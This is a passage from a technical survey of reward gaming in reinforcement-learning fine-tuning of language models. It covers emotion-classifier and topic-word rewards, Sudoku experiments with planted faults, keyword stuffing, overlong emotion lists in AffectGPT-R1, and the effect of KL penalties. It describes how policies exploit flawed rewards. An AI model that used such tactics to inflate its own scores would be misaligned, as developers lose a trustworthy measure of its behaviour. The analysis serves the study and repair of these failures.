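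Their classifier was weak, though. For human replies, its first choice matched the emoji the person had used only 32.1% of the time, and its top five included that emoji 57.8% of the time. For the system's own replies, the classifier's first choice was the wanted emoji 42.1% of the time. But the system wrote five candidates for each message and kept the one for which the same classifier gave the wanted emoji the highest probability, which would raise this figure even if the system didn't express emotions more clearly than people did. The version without the emotion reward also used this selection and did almost as well, while a simpler model, for which Zhou and Wang mention no such selection, reached 33.9%.

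Human judgments give the reward some independent support. Judges compared each version's replies with the simpler model's for how well they fit the emoji. The version with the reward won 50.0% of comparisons and lost 19.6%, while the version without it won 48.4% and lost 26.2%. The judges did not compare the two versions directly, so the small difference is only suggestive.

### A reward for the emotional course of a story

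Brahman and Chaturvedi (2020), in *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling*, wanted GPT-2 to write five-sentence stories in which the main character's feelings follow a given course, such as joy, then anger, then sadness. They divided each story into its first sentence, the middle three and the last, and averaged the classifier probabilities of the wanted emotions:

r = (1/3) × [p(e₁|x₁) + p(e₂|x₂) + p(e₃|x₃)]

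Here eⱼ is the emotion wanted in segment xⱼ. Because the reward is an average, high probabilities in some segments can make up for a low one in another. A story with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05 gets a reward of 0.68, more than a story with 0.65 in every segment, even though the first story's ending almost certainly has the wrong emotion.

They also tried a reward based on COMET, a model that predicts how people react to events. For each sentence, COMET produced a phrase for the main character's reaction, such as "annoyed", and the reward measured how close in meaning the sequence of phrases was to the target emotions. Both versions combined REINFORCE with the ordinary training objective.

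| Model | Classifier reward (%) | COMET reward (%) | All three emotions correct (%) | Stories with a repeated four-word phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no emotions given | 47.9 | 69.0 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Emotions given as input, no reward | 62.9 | 74.1 | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Trained on COMET reward | 63.9 | 76.6 | 33.6 | 10.1 |
| Trained on classifier reward | 67.6 | 75.9 | 37.6 | 13.3 |

Each reward did best on its own measure, and the classifier was also used to check whether the three emotions were correct, so those scores don't show which reward was better. Human judges preferred the classifier-reward model's stories 52.3% of the time and the other model's 38.0%. On a scale from 0 to 3, they also rated the classifier-reward model's stories higher for following the emotions (1.77 against 1.57) and for content (1.73 against 1.58).

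Unlike some of the 2022 chatbot's replies, these stories did not become incoherent. One likely reason is that the reward rose only modestly. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the emotions as input, and training on the classifier then added less than five points. The ordinary training objective also continued to push the model towards normal stories.

The classifier had to distinguish the emotion a text is about from the emotion its narrator feels, which GoEmotions does not do. In Brahman and Chaturvedi's example, "My boss was very angry and decided to fire me", the text is about anger but the narrator feels upset. They adapted their classifier using stories labeled automatically with help from COMET. On 250 sentences, human workers agreed with the adapted classifier's labels 70% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

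### Three causes of gaming in one test

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trace reward gaming to three faults in the data used to train the reward: systematic labelling errors, accidental correlations in correctly labelled data, and a lack of examples of the text the policy later writes (covariate shift).

The researchers tested each cause separately using Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. A small model received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid as a sequence of digits and had to write the rest. Its reward was the probability a classifier gave that the finished grid was valid. The researchers trained each classifier on valid and invalid grids, and planted a different fault in each one's training data.

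| Cause | Planted fault | Classifier accuracy on test data | Reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling errors | 500 of 1,000,000 grids are invalid but labelled valid, and all 500 end in 7 | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Accidental correlation | 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a digit in the last nine cells | 99.9% | 0.98 for invalid grids with no such repeat | 7% in the first 1,500 steps |
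| Covariate shift | every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

The classifiers passed the usual test because the test data had the same faults as the training data. If a reward of 0.8 were an accurate probability, about 80% of the grids would have been valid. On the data with labelling errors, a model trained simply to imitate the examples labelled valid got 74.7% right.

Pang and colleagues included a KL penalty, but in the Sudoku runs they mostly chose the coefficient that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming the reward. They said they aimed to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. Their experiments with real text and the evidence on emotion classifiers show how each cause appears outside Sudoku.

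### Labelling errors

In the Sudoku experiment, the 500 mislabelled grids were only 0.05% of the data, but no correctly labelled grid ended in 7. When the researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. Soon after training began, about 85% of the policy's grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct answers.

GoEmotions has far more disputed labels than that. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked its own workers whether the original labels of 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate and counted strong errors in 308. The Next Web reported the audit in July 2022. Surge's examples include "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO", labelled as anger, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite.", labelled as love. The company blames the lack of context and the choice of raters, who were native English speakers from India. It argues that this made them less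 familiar with American slang and politics.

Surge sells labelling, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault. Demszky and colleagues had also cited research in which Indian and US English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. Other checks also find plenty of disagreement, though not all of it is error. In *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 shared at least one label with the human raters on only 16,592 of 42,287 GoEmotions comments. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) argues that variation in emotion labels often reflects reasonable differences in reading. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) gives "I'm not crying, you're crying" as an example of an ambiguous comment, with labels ranging from annoyance to sadness and embarrassment.

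For a reward, the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If raters missed 30% of joyful comments at random, the probability of joy that a classifier should learn from their labels would be multiplied by 0.7 for every kind of comment, and the ranking would stay the same. Errors that follow a visible feature of the text change the ranking. If raters often mistook swearing for anger, as Surge's examples suggest, a policy rewarded for anger could gain reward by adding swear words to calm sentences, and one rewarded for joy would lose reward by using slang that joyful people use. Surge did not publish a rate for each type of error, so the size of this effect is unknown.

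### Words that stand in for an emotion

Accurate labels can also mislead a classifier. In the second Sudoku experiment, every label was correct, but almost all the grids labeled invalid had a repeated digit near the end, so the classifier could do well by detecting only those repeats. The policy quickly learned to avoid them, and 92.8% of the grids without one were still invalid.

Pang and colleagues found the same fault in real translation data. Experts had marked the errors in machine translations from Chinese, and a classifier learned from these marks to judge whether each word was free of error. The experts had accepted 98.3% of ellipses, so the classifier rewarded ellipses, and after training more than three quarters of the translations contained one. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 23.1 before training and never exceeded 21.0 in these runs.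 In another run the model overused "conduct", a rare word that the experts had marked as correct about 95% of the time. It wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence" of a virus, where the human translator had written that they reported it.

Emotion labels correlate strongly with particular words. Demszky and colleagues measured which words were most typical of each emotion, and the strongest associations were "love" with love, "thanks" with gratitude and "lol" with amusement. The classifier is also most accurate on these three emotions. That accuracy may depend heavily on a single word for each emotion, which a policy can add to any reply. The most typical word for pride is "proud", and the 2022 system that scored best for pride on GPT-3 may have relied on a similar correlation.

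Negation and sarcasm are difficult because both use the vocabulary of one feeling to express another. "Not" and "don't" are among the five most typical words for both approval and disapproval, so those words alone can't separate the two labels, and the classifier's F1 is below 0.4 on both. In Surge's example about cold McDonald's, the raters seem to have missed the sarcasm. A classifier trained on such labels learns to give sarcastic replies a high score for love.

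### Text unlike the training data

In the third Sudoku experiment, the classifier's training data contained only grids ending in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings, which the policy could also write.

The same thing happened with summaries. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser using a reward from a classifier that judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The classifier was 79% accurate on held-out data. The shortest summary in the training data was seven tokens long, but more than 90% of the trained system's summaries had two tokens or fewer, too few to easily contradict an article.

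The researchers also trained a German–English translation model on BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. The BLEURT score on test data rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more repetitive. Only 0.02% of the translations used to train BLEURT repeated more than 40% of their three-word sequences. Among translations of long passages, those with that much repetition had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, and those with little repetition averaged 42.3. The reward therefore did not discourage repetition, and raising the KL coefficient did not remove it.

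GoEmotions is narrow too. Its comments are at most 30 tokens long, so a three-paragraph chatbot reply is outside the range of the data. A change in the source of the text can be enough to make a classifier less accurate. Öhman and Koufakou tested classifiers trained on one dataset on texts from another. Overall, these classifiers were 55% less able to separate texts with a label from texts without it than classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test texts. For surprise in the BRIGHTER texts, a classifier trained on BRIGHTER ranked a surprised text above an unsurprised one 88% of the time. One trained on GoEmotions did so 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on BRIGHTER and one trained on film subtitles also ranked two collections of tweets in opposite orders by how much surprise they contained.

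During training, the classifier scores text written by a model, and emotion classifiers seem to have particular trouble with such text. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, collected 60,000 short texts from six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 1,000 for each of ten categories per model. Classifiers trained on human texts did poorly on the models' texts, and vice versa. The prompts may explain part of this gap, because they told the models not to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Those words are a classifier's easiest clues, and a policy trained for reward could use them freely. The results also may not hold for newer models, since the ones tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

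One response is to adapt the classifier first. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of fiction by language models, retrained a GoEmotions-style classifier on literary sentences that GPT-5.5 had labelled. The classifier reached an average F1 of 0.623 on a coarser set of emotions but missed many cases of surprise and curiosity. The researchers expect it to miss them equally often in human and model-written stories, which would keep comparisons between the two fair. Alsadhan's results are a reason to test that assumption, particularly because the retraining data included none of the model-written stories under study.

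### Single words, identity terms and dialect

A direct way to find out which words a reward favours is to score all of them. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. These models are similar to emotion classifiers, but they learn from people's choices between replies instead of from emotion labels. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as the answer.

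In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "love" 4.34, so capital letters alone raised the word's score. "Wonder", "HOPE" and "bliss" were also near the top. Much of the bottom was slurs and words for violent crimes, but some harmless words also scored very low. "Pathologist" got −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31. The ten models often ranked tokens differently, even when they came from the same developer, and they tended to score common ones too high.

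"Blacks" also scored −9.25. When the researchers searched for longer answers, they found that the models systematically gave lower scores to references to groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". They suggest this may result from training against harmful text. If such terms appear mainly in hateful replies that raters reject, a model can learn to penalise the term instead of the hatred. The correlation is accidental, as with ellipses, but here a policy would learn to avoid mentioning certain people.

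Dialect could have a similar effect. Pang and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators favoured some varieties of English over others, and warn that a policy could learn to write in the favoured variety, though they did not measure this. The GoEmotions raters' apparent trouble with American slang is a related risk for an emotion reward.

Testing every token in an emotion classifier's vocabulary would take little compute, because BERT's standard vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens. A developer could add each one to a neutral sentence and list those that raise the joy score most, before a policy is trained on the classifier's scores. This search would miss weaknesses that involve longer patterns, such as repetition.

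### Repairing the reward

An effective remedy, according to Pang and colleagues, is to repeatedly collect human labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the classifier. If a policy has begun to fill its replies with "yay", raters can mark those replies as not joyful, which gives the classifier examples that its training data lacked. But each round costs money, and new labels from the same kind of raters will repeat any misreading those raters share.

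They also suggest training a second classifier to distinguish the policy's outputs from human text, and rewarding the policy for outputs classified as human. This could catch obvious gibberish, but it would do little about fluent replies that use "love" sarcastically, since people write those too.

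## The topic-word count as a reward, and how it is met without the topic

A topic-word count uses a short list of words and a way of matching them, so a developer can work out many of its failures by hand before training anything. An emotion classifier's failures are harder to predict because it learns its rule from labelled text, and that rule is hard to read from the model's parameters.

### From a topic to a number

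The developer first has to choose the list. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steered GPT-2 towards seven topics using lists from an earlier system, and the lists differ greatly in quality. The space list has 18 words, nearly all unmistakable, such as "astronaut" and "galaxy". The religion list has more than 150, including "affect", "issue" and "growth", and the military list includes "company", "leave" and "major". "Order" is on the lists for politics, law and religion, so a sentence about an order for lunch scores for all three. A short list misses much of the topic, while a long one includes words that people mostly use for other things. In one of the paper's samples, unsteered GPT-2 wrote about the "state" of an industry and the "majority" of a readership, and both words match the politics list.

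Next, the program splits the reply into words, usually by cutting at spaces and punctuation. If it also cuts at hyphens, it will never find "hand-to-hand", and if it strips all punctuation, "C++" becomes "C". The program could instead search the whole reply for each listed word's string of letters, but it would then find "war" in "software" and "base" in "baseball", so a reply about baseball would count as military. Ignoring capitals lets the program find "Baseball" at the start of a sentence, but it also makes the name Mia match "MIA" (missing in action), another entry on the military list.

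Plurals and other word forms need a rule too. If the list has only "coach", whole-word matching misses "coaches" and "coaching". One option is to list every form, but it is easy to miss some. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used nine words for weddings: "wedding", "weddings", "wed", "marry", "married", "marriage", "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon". This list lacks "marries", "brides" and "newlyweds". Another option is a stemmer, a program that cuts off word endings. The widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so a reply about university fees would score on the space list. A lemmatiser, which looks up the dictionary form, avoids that mistake and can connect "won" with "win", but it is slower and sometimes needs the part of speech.

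The politics list mistakenly includes "imports" twice, so a program that goes through the list and counts each entry's occurrences would count every use of that word twice.

### Five rewards from the same matches

Let n be the number of words in a reply y, and C(y) the number of those words that match an entry on the list, counting repeats. A developer can turn the matches into a reward in at least five ways.

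| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total count | C(y) |
| Count divided by length | C(y) / n |
| Presence | 1 if C(y) ≥ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Distinct words | number of different list entries that occur in y |
| Capped count | min(C(y), k), for a chosen limit k |

Researchers have used most of these counting rules, either as rewards or as measures. Su and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the partner's replies contained a listed word, applying the presence rule to each reply and adding up the results. The 2022 topic reward uses one of the first two rules in the table. Turner and colleagues used presence to sort documents and an average count to compare settings, and Yang and Klein counted distinct words. Keyword checks in current instruction training are mostly presence rules.

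### Four replies about a Saturday

Suppose that the topic is sports and the list has six words: "athlete", "baseball", "coach", "goal", "team" and "tennis". The user asks, "What did you do on Saturday?", and the policy gives four replies:

- Relevant: "I watched a baseball game and our team won."
- Word string: "Baseball tennis coach team athlete baseball baseball baseball."
- Relevant, no listed word: "My sister ran her first marathon in four hours."
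- Bus: "The coach to Leeds was late, so I missed lunch."

With a cap of 2, the rewards are as follows.

| Reply | Total count | Divided by length | Presence | Distinct words | Capped count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 2 | 0.22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Word string | 8 | 1.00 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Relevant, no listed word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total count, the count divided by length and the distinct-word count all rank the word string first. Counting distinct words removes the reward for repeating "baseball", which lowers the string's score from 8 to 5, but a list of different topic words still scores higher than a sentence. Presence and the cap give the string and the relevant reply the same reward. Presence also gives the bus example the same reward as the baseball game example. None of the five rules rewards the marathon example.

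The rules differ only in how they use the matches. A different rule can change the reward for repetition and length, but it cannot correct false or missed matches.

If the four replies formed one GRPO group, the mean total count would be 2.75. The relevant reply has a count of 2, which is below the mean, so training would make it less probable. Dividing the count by length has the same effect here, since the relevant reply scores 0.22 against a mean of 0.33. If the reward were presence or the capped count, the relevant reply would score above the mean, but so would the word string.

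### Stuffing and repetition

Under an uncapped count, the easiest way to gain reward is to add listed words without a sentence around them. Yang and Klein's experiments clearly demonstrate this, though without reinforcement learning. One of their baselines, WDEC (weighted decoding), adds a fixed amount to GPT-2's raw score for every listed word at every step. They tuned that amount on a list of fantasy words such as "dragon" and "vampire", with 60 samples per setting.

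| Amount added | Distinct listed words per text | Different words as a share of all words | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 34.5 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 34.7 |
| 8 | 1.90 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.5 |
| 32 | 2.35 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 7.5 |

Going from 4 to 8 more than triples the number of distinct listed words, while the variety of the vocabulary falls by almost 90%. The measure counts each listed word only once, so a second "dragon" adds nothing to the score. But it doesn't penalise repeats either, and the score still rises as the text collapses into repetition.

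Yang and Klein chose 4 because it was the only value at which the listed words appeared reasonably often without a total collapse. The output still collapsed on their seven test topics. One politics sample starts with a sentence about taxing imports and then repeats "imports" until the text ends. The duplicate entry on the list may have contributed, if the program boosted that word twice.

Stuffing can pass as ordinary language. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites users' queries for a video search engine, trained with a reward from the engine's relevance model. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to documents that shared words with the query. The rewriter learned to add hedging clauses that named several things the user might have meant, which covered more keywords and raised the reward.

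The same episode shows a weakness of caps. To match the live system, the reward was computed on a rewritten query cut off at a maximum length, so text beyond that point did not affect it. A rewriter that increasingly ran past the limit therefore got much the same reward as one that stopped in time. A capped word count has a similar weakness, because after k matches the reply can continue with forty more listed words, or with nonsense, without lowering the reward.

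### Double meanings, mentions and missing words

In one WDEC sample, GPT-2 was steered towards the military but wrote what reads like a satisfied customer's review. It mentions a "company", its "staff" and "service", the absence of "major" issues, "peace" of mind, and a purchase described as "mine". These words are all on the military list, so the review would score highly even if the reward counted each word only once, although it has nothing to do with the military. Removing ambiguous words from the list helps, but it also removes matches from real military text, which also discusses companies, staff and mines.

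Negated mentions are less of a problem when rewarding a topic than when rewarding an emotion, because "I hate baseball" is still about sport, whereas "I'm not happy" is not joyful. The count still fails when a reply declines the topic. "Let's not talk about baseball, tennis or the team again" has three matches, one more than the relevant reply in the example.

Words in quotations and titles also count. Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL by adding a vector to its internal activations. They obtained the vector by comparing a prompt about constantly discussing weddings with one about not doing so. One continuation is about an episode of something called "Wedding Season", which explains how one is supposed to talk about weddings. It has three matches but does not describe a wedding. By the presence rule, over 90% of completions succeeded at the best setting, compared with about 2% without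 steering. That figure does not separate texts about a wedding from texts that only use the word. For a range of other topics, Turner and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge whether each completion was relevant, which can catch such cases but relies on another model.

Missed synonyms cause the opposite error, and training can make it worse. The marathon reply scores 0, which is below the average of any group in which another reply has a match. The policy then learns to avoid marathons when the developer wants it to talk about sport, and its replies about sport narrow towards the six listed words. One of Yang and Klein's better space samples mentions humanity's first city on Mars, but "Mars" is not on the space list. Adding words to a list fills such gaps but also creates more double meanings.

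### Shorter and longer replies

Dividing by length means that every unlisted word lowers the reward. If the policy shortens "I watched a baseball game and our team won" to "Baseball team", its reward rises from 0.22 to 1. The single word "Baseball" also scores 1, the highest possible reward, so a longer answer can't score higher.

If the count isn't divided by length, longer replies tend to score higher. Repeating the relevant reply ten times raises the total count from 2 to 20. Even a policy that never stuffs its replies with topic words can gain by rambling, because longer text contains more accidental matches. If GPT-3's office score of 0.1 without a prompt is a plain count, replies ten times as long would average about one office word at the same rate.

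The other three rules limit the advantage of longer replies but don't remove it. Under the presence rule, a longer reply has more chances to contain a match, but matches after the first add nothing. The capped count stops rising at k. The distinct count stops rising only when the reply has used every word on the list, which would take a very long reply for a list of more than 150 religious words. A developer can remove the advantage by fixing the length, as Yang and Klein did with samples of 80 tokens, but the right length for a chatbot's reply depends on the question.

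### A test on words the model was not given

Yang and Klein decided against measuring success by the rate of listed words, because a model can score highly by "simply returning the words" on the list. They wanted to know whether the model had generalised from the list to the topic, so they tested it on words that were not on the list.

The held-out list replaces each original word with its nearest neighbour in GloVe, a set of numerical word representations based on which words occur together in a large body of text. Neighbours that contain a word on the original list, or are contained in one, are rejected, which excludes most plurals. For example, "cosmonaut" replaces "astronaut". Success is measured as the average number of distinct held-out words per text.

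Their own method, FUDGE, also works differently from WDEC. It chooses each next token x according to

P(x | text so far, topic) ∝ P(topic | text so far, x) × P(x | text so far)

The last factor is GPT-2's ordinary probability. The factor before it comes from a small classifier that estimates whether listed words will appear later if the text continues with x. A word that isn't on the list can therefore become more probable if it makes a listed word more likely to follow. In one space sample, FUDGE generated "mysterious ship" and then described the ship landing on Earth. The list includes "earth" but not "ship".

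Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with plain GPT-2, a fine-tuned GPT-2, WDEC and PPLM, an earlier method that adjusts the model's activations. Each system wrote 420 texts. Three workers judged each pair of texts, one from FUDGE and one from another system. They marked one, both or neither as on topic and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | Held-out words per text | Share rated on topic | Fluency | Different words as a share of all words |
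|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 0.22 | 0.16 | 4.11 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 3.95 | 0.29 |
| WDEC | 0.14 | 0.49 | 2.50 | 0.16 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 0.35 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 4.16 to 4.30 | 0.34 |

Apart from WDEC, the held-out words put the systems in the same order as the workers did. The test also gives WDEC the lowest score, as Yang and Klein intended. When they counted the listed words instead, on the fantasy list, WDEC at its chosen setting scored 0.57 and FUDGE 0.28. The two results are not strictly comparable because the topics differ, but the reversal is what one would expect if WDEC mostly repeats the words it was given.

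Human workers, however, marked 49% of WDEC's texts as on topic, three times the share for unsteered GPT-2 and slightly more than for PPLM. A text that keeps repeating "imports" is loosely about trade. The workers also gave WDEC a low fluency rating, and without that rating, stuffing would have looked fairly successful. The held-out test understates how on topic the texts are. It ranks WDEC below the unsteered model, probably because repeated words leave little room for other words in 80 tokens.

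The held-out test also has the usual faults of word lists. FUDGE averaged 0.59 held-out words per text, so at most 59% of its texts contained one, yet workers judged about three quarters to be on topic. The nearest neighbours include odd words such as "actress" for space (presumably from "star"), "cake" and "taxi" for computers, and "pants" for law. The religion list has "Him", "Always" and "Best", and since matching ignores capitals, these everyday words count as signs of religion. Such words probably explain part of the 0.22 for unsteered GPT-2.

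Like perplexity or coherence, a held-out list stops being an independent check once a developer adds it to the reward.

### Lists of emotion words in AffectGPT-R1

More recently, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-R1*, also used word matching as a reward, but for recognizing emotions rather than for conversation. They trained a model to name the emotions of the person in a video clip. The model may use any emotion words, and its reward depends on how well they match the words that human annotators chose.

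The matching rules are far more elaborate than those for the topic lists. The researchers had GPT generate the forms and synonyms of each emotion word, merging the results of several calls. The program maps "happiness" to "happy", then maps synonyms such as "joyful" to the same word. Finally, it uses emotion wheels, charts with broad emotions near the centre and finer ones further out, to replace each fine emotion with its broad one. It removes duplicates and computes F1 between the two sets of groups:

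F1 = 2m / (p + t)

Here p is the number of groups in the model's answer, t is the number in the annotators' answer, and m is the number they share. The reward averages this over five wheels.

F1 only partly guards against long lists. A wrong group raises p and lowers the score, but synonyms fall into a group that is already there, so they don't change it. Guessing a new group also raises the expected score whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.67, a guess that is wrong 60% of the time still raises the expected score.

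During training, the model began to give long answers full of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues call this reward hacking and explain that synonyms don't lower the score, while each extra word may match something. They had also dropped the KL penalty because it limited performance, so nothing in the reward kept the answers close to their original length.

Rewards for written criticism have failed in a similar way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model that judges other models' answers for making the same criticisms as people did. When the reward measured only the share of human criticisms covered, the model wrote far too many criticisms. A reward based on F1 worked better at first, but in long runs the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Lian and colleagues' program deletes exact duplicates, which stops a model from gaining reward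 through exact repetition but not through synonyms.

### What the length penalties changed

Lian and colleagues tried multiplying the reward by a penalty factor. It equals 1 if the number of words in the answer, a, is no greater than the number of words the annotators gave, b. For longer answers they tested three versions:

- P₁ = 1 / (a − b + 1)
- P₂ = b / a
- P₃ = log b / log a

Suppose the annotators chose "angry" and "sad", and all five wheels group "furious" and "irritated" with anger and "unhappy" with sadness, but put "surprised" in a separate group.

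| Answer | No penalty | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| angry, sad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| angry, sad, surprised | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| angry, furious, irritated, sad, unhappy | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Without a penalty, the five-word answer scores the same as the ideal one, and the ideal answer plus a wrong guess scores higher than an answer that names only one emotion. With any of the three penalties, the five-word answer scores lower than the ideal one, and the answer with the wrong guess scores lower than the one that names only one emotion.

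Lian and colleagues call P₃ the mildest version, which is true when the annotators gave three or more words. If the annotators gave only one word, log b is zero, and the formula gives any longer answer no reward, even if it includes the right word.

The follow-up, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repeated each penalised run three times. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 62.52% on the F1-based measure across 532 test clips.

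| Penalty | Score, single run | Mean of three runs | Overlong answers | Reward degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported | yes | no |
| P₁ | 67.60 | 67.74 | no | yes |
| P₂ | 67.79 | 68.05 | no | no |
| P₃ | 68.05 | 68.00 | no | no |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃, because the strictest penalty degraded the reward during training. Scores differ between the penalties only about as much as they vary between runs.

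With P₃, the model kept 5.53 of the 5.87 points it had gained from training. The long lists therefore contributed almost nothing to the final score, and the model produced them mainly because the reward had not penalised them. A small correction to the reward was enough to remove them because the annotators' answer for each clip provides a sensible length. A sports reply has no such reference number, so a developer who wants to penalise surplus topic words must guess how many are enough.

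The penalty also did not solve the problem outside the training task. On four collections of clips where the task is only to tell positive from negative sentiment, the trained model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower than before reinforcement learning. Its emotion score in the same comparison is 68.05, which matches the run with P₃, so these results most likely include the penalty. Lian and colleagues attribute the decline partly to the model still producing too many emotion words, even where "positive" or "negative" would have been enough.

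## How the optimiser turns a score into changed text

When the objective includes a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the distribution over texts that training moves towards. We can use it to work out how common an odd but high-scoring text will become, and to see why a word count used as a reward needs a stronger penalty than a classifier probability.

### The objective and its optimum

For a fixed prompt, the usual objective is

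J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log (π(y) / ρ(y))

The first sum is the policy's average reward, and the second is its KL divergence from the reference model ρ. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. It then differentiates with respect to the probability of a single text and sets the result to zero:

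r(y) − β [log (π(y) / ρ(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log ρ(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every text. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all texts. In words: multiply each text's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one text's reward is higher than another's by β, the odds between them shift by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

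*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the objective also equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as bringing the policy closer to π*.

Actual training only approximates π*, because the optimiser learns from the texts that the policy samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* with a small version of GPT-2. The model wrote at most two tokens after "This man is a", and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a token from a list of mostly swear words. REINFORCE and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first but not much further,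 because the model then rarely sampled the bad outputs.

### Three replies under different penalties

Suppose a user asks about a weekend and the reference model can give three replies: "Not much happened" with probability 0.90, "We had a lovely picnic" with 0.09, and "Yay yay yay!" with 0.01. The classifier gives them joy probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.95.

At β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(0.1) = 1.11, exp(1.2) = 3.32 and exp(1.9) = 6.69. Multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.995, 0.299 and 0.067, which add up to 1.36. Dividing each product by 1.36 gives the first row of new shares below.

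| Penalty | "Not much" | "Picnic" | "Yay" | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1.30 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 3.54 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 4.61 |

If readers find only the picnic reply joyful, the true quality peaks near β = 0.2 and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising. This is a small example of over-optimisation, and it happens even though the classifier ranks the picnic reply far above the dull one.

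Without a penalty, the optimiser puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that an accurate reward would not prevent it. Even if that reply is the best one, a chatbot that gives it to everyone is a poor one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. The KL penalty counteracts the pressure towards collapse but does not remove it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

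### Replies that the policy drops

With a penalty, every text that the reference model can write keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But the guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.1, the probability of "Not much happened" falls from 90% to 0.9%, so few users would see it.

The penalty is also lopsided. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a study of training on reasoning problems, it applies when a policy writes text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not when the policy stops writing good text that the reference model would have written. A policy can therefore narrow to a few "shortcut" kinds of answer with little penalty, provided the reference model sometimes gives such answers too.

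A policy that keeps only a fraction q of the reference model's replies, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the reference model. Keeping a tenth gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, which at β = 0.1 subtracts 0.23 from the objective. Dropping nine tenths of all ordinary replies therefore raises the objective if the remaining tenth scores more than 0.23 above the average. The KL divergence with the two distributions swapped does rise sharply when a policy drops text, and *ARMOR* uses it to detect such narrowing.

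### The optimum as conditioning on a label

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference, in which new evidence updates a prior distribution. The reading is exact when the reward is β times the logarithm of the classifier probability. The multiplier exp(r/β) is then the probability itself:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × p(joy | y) / Z

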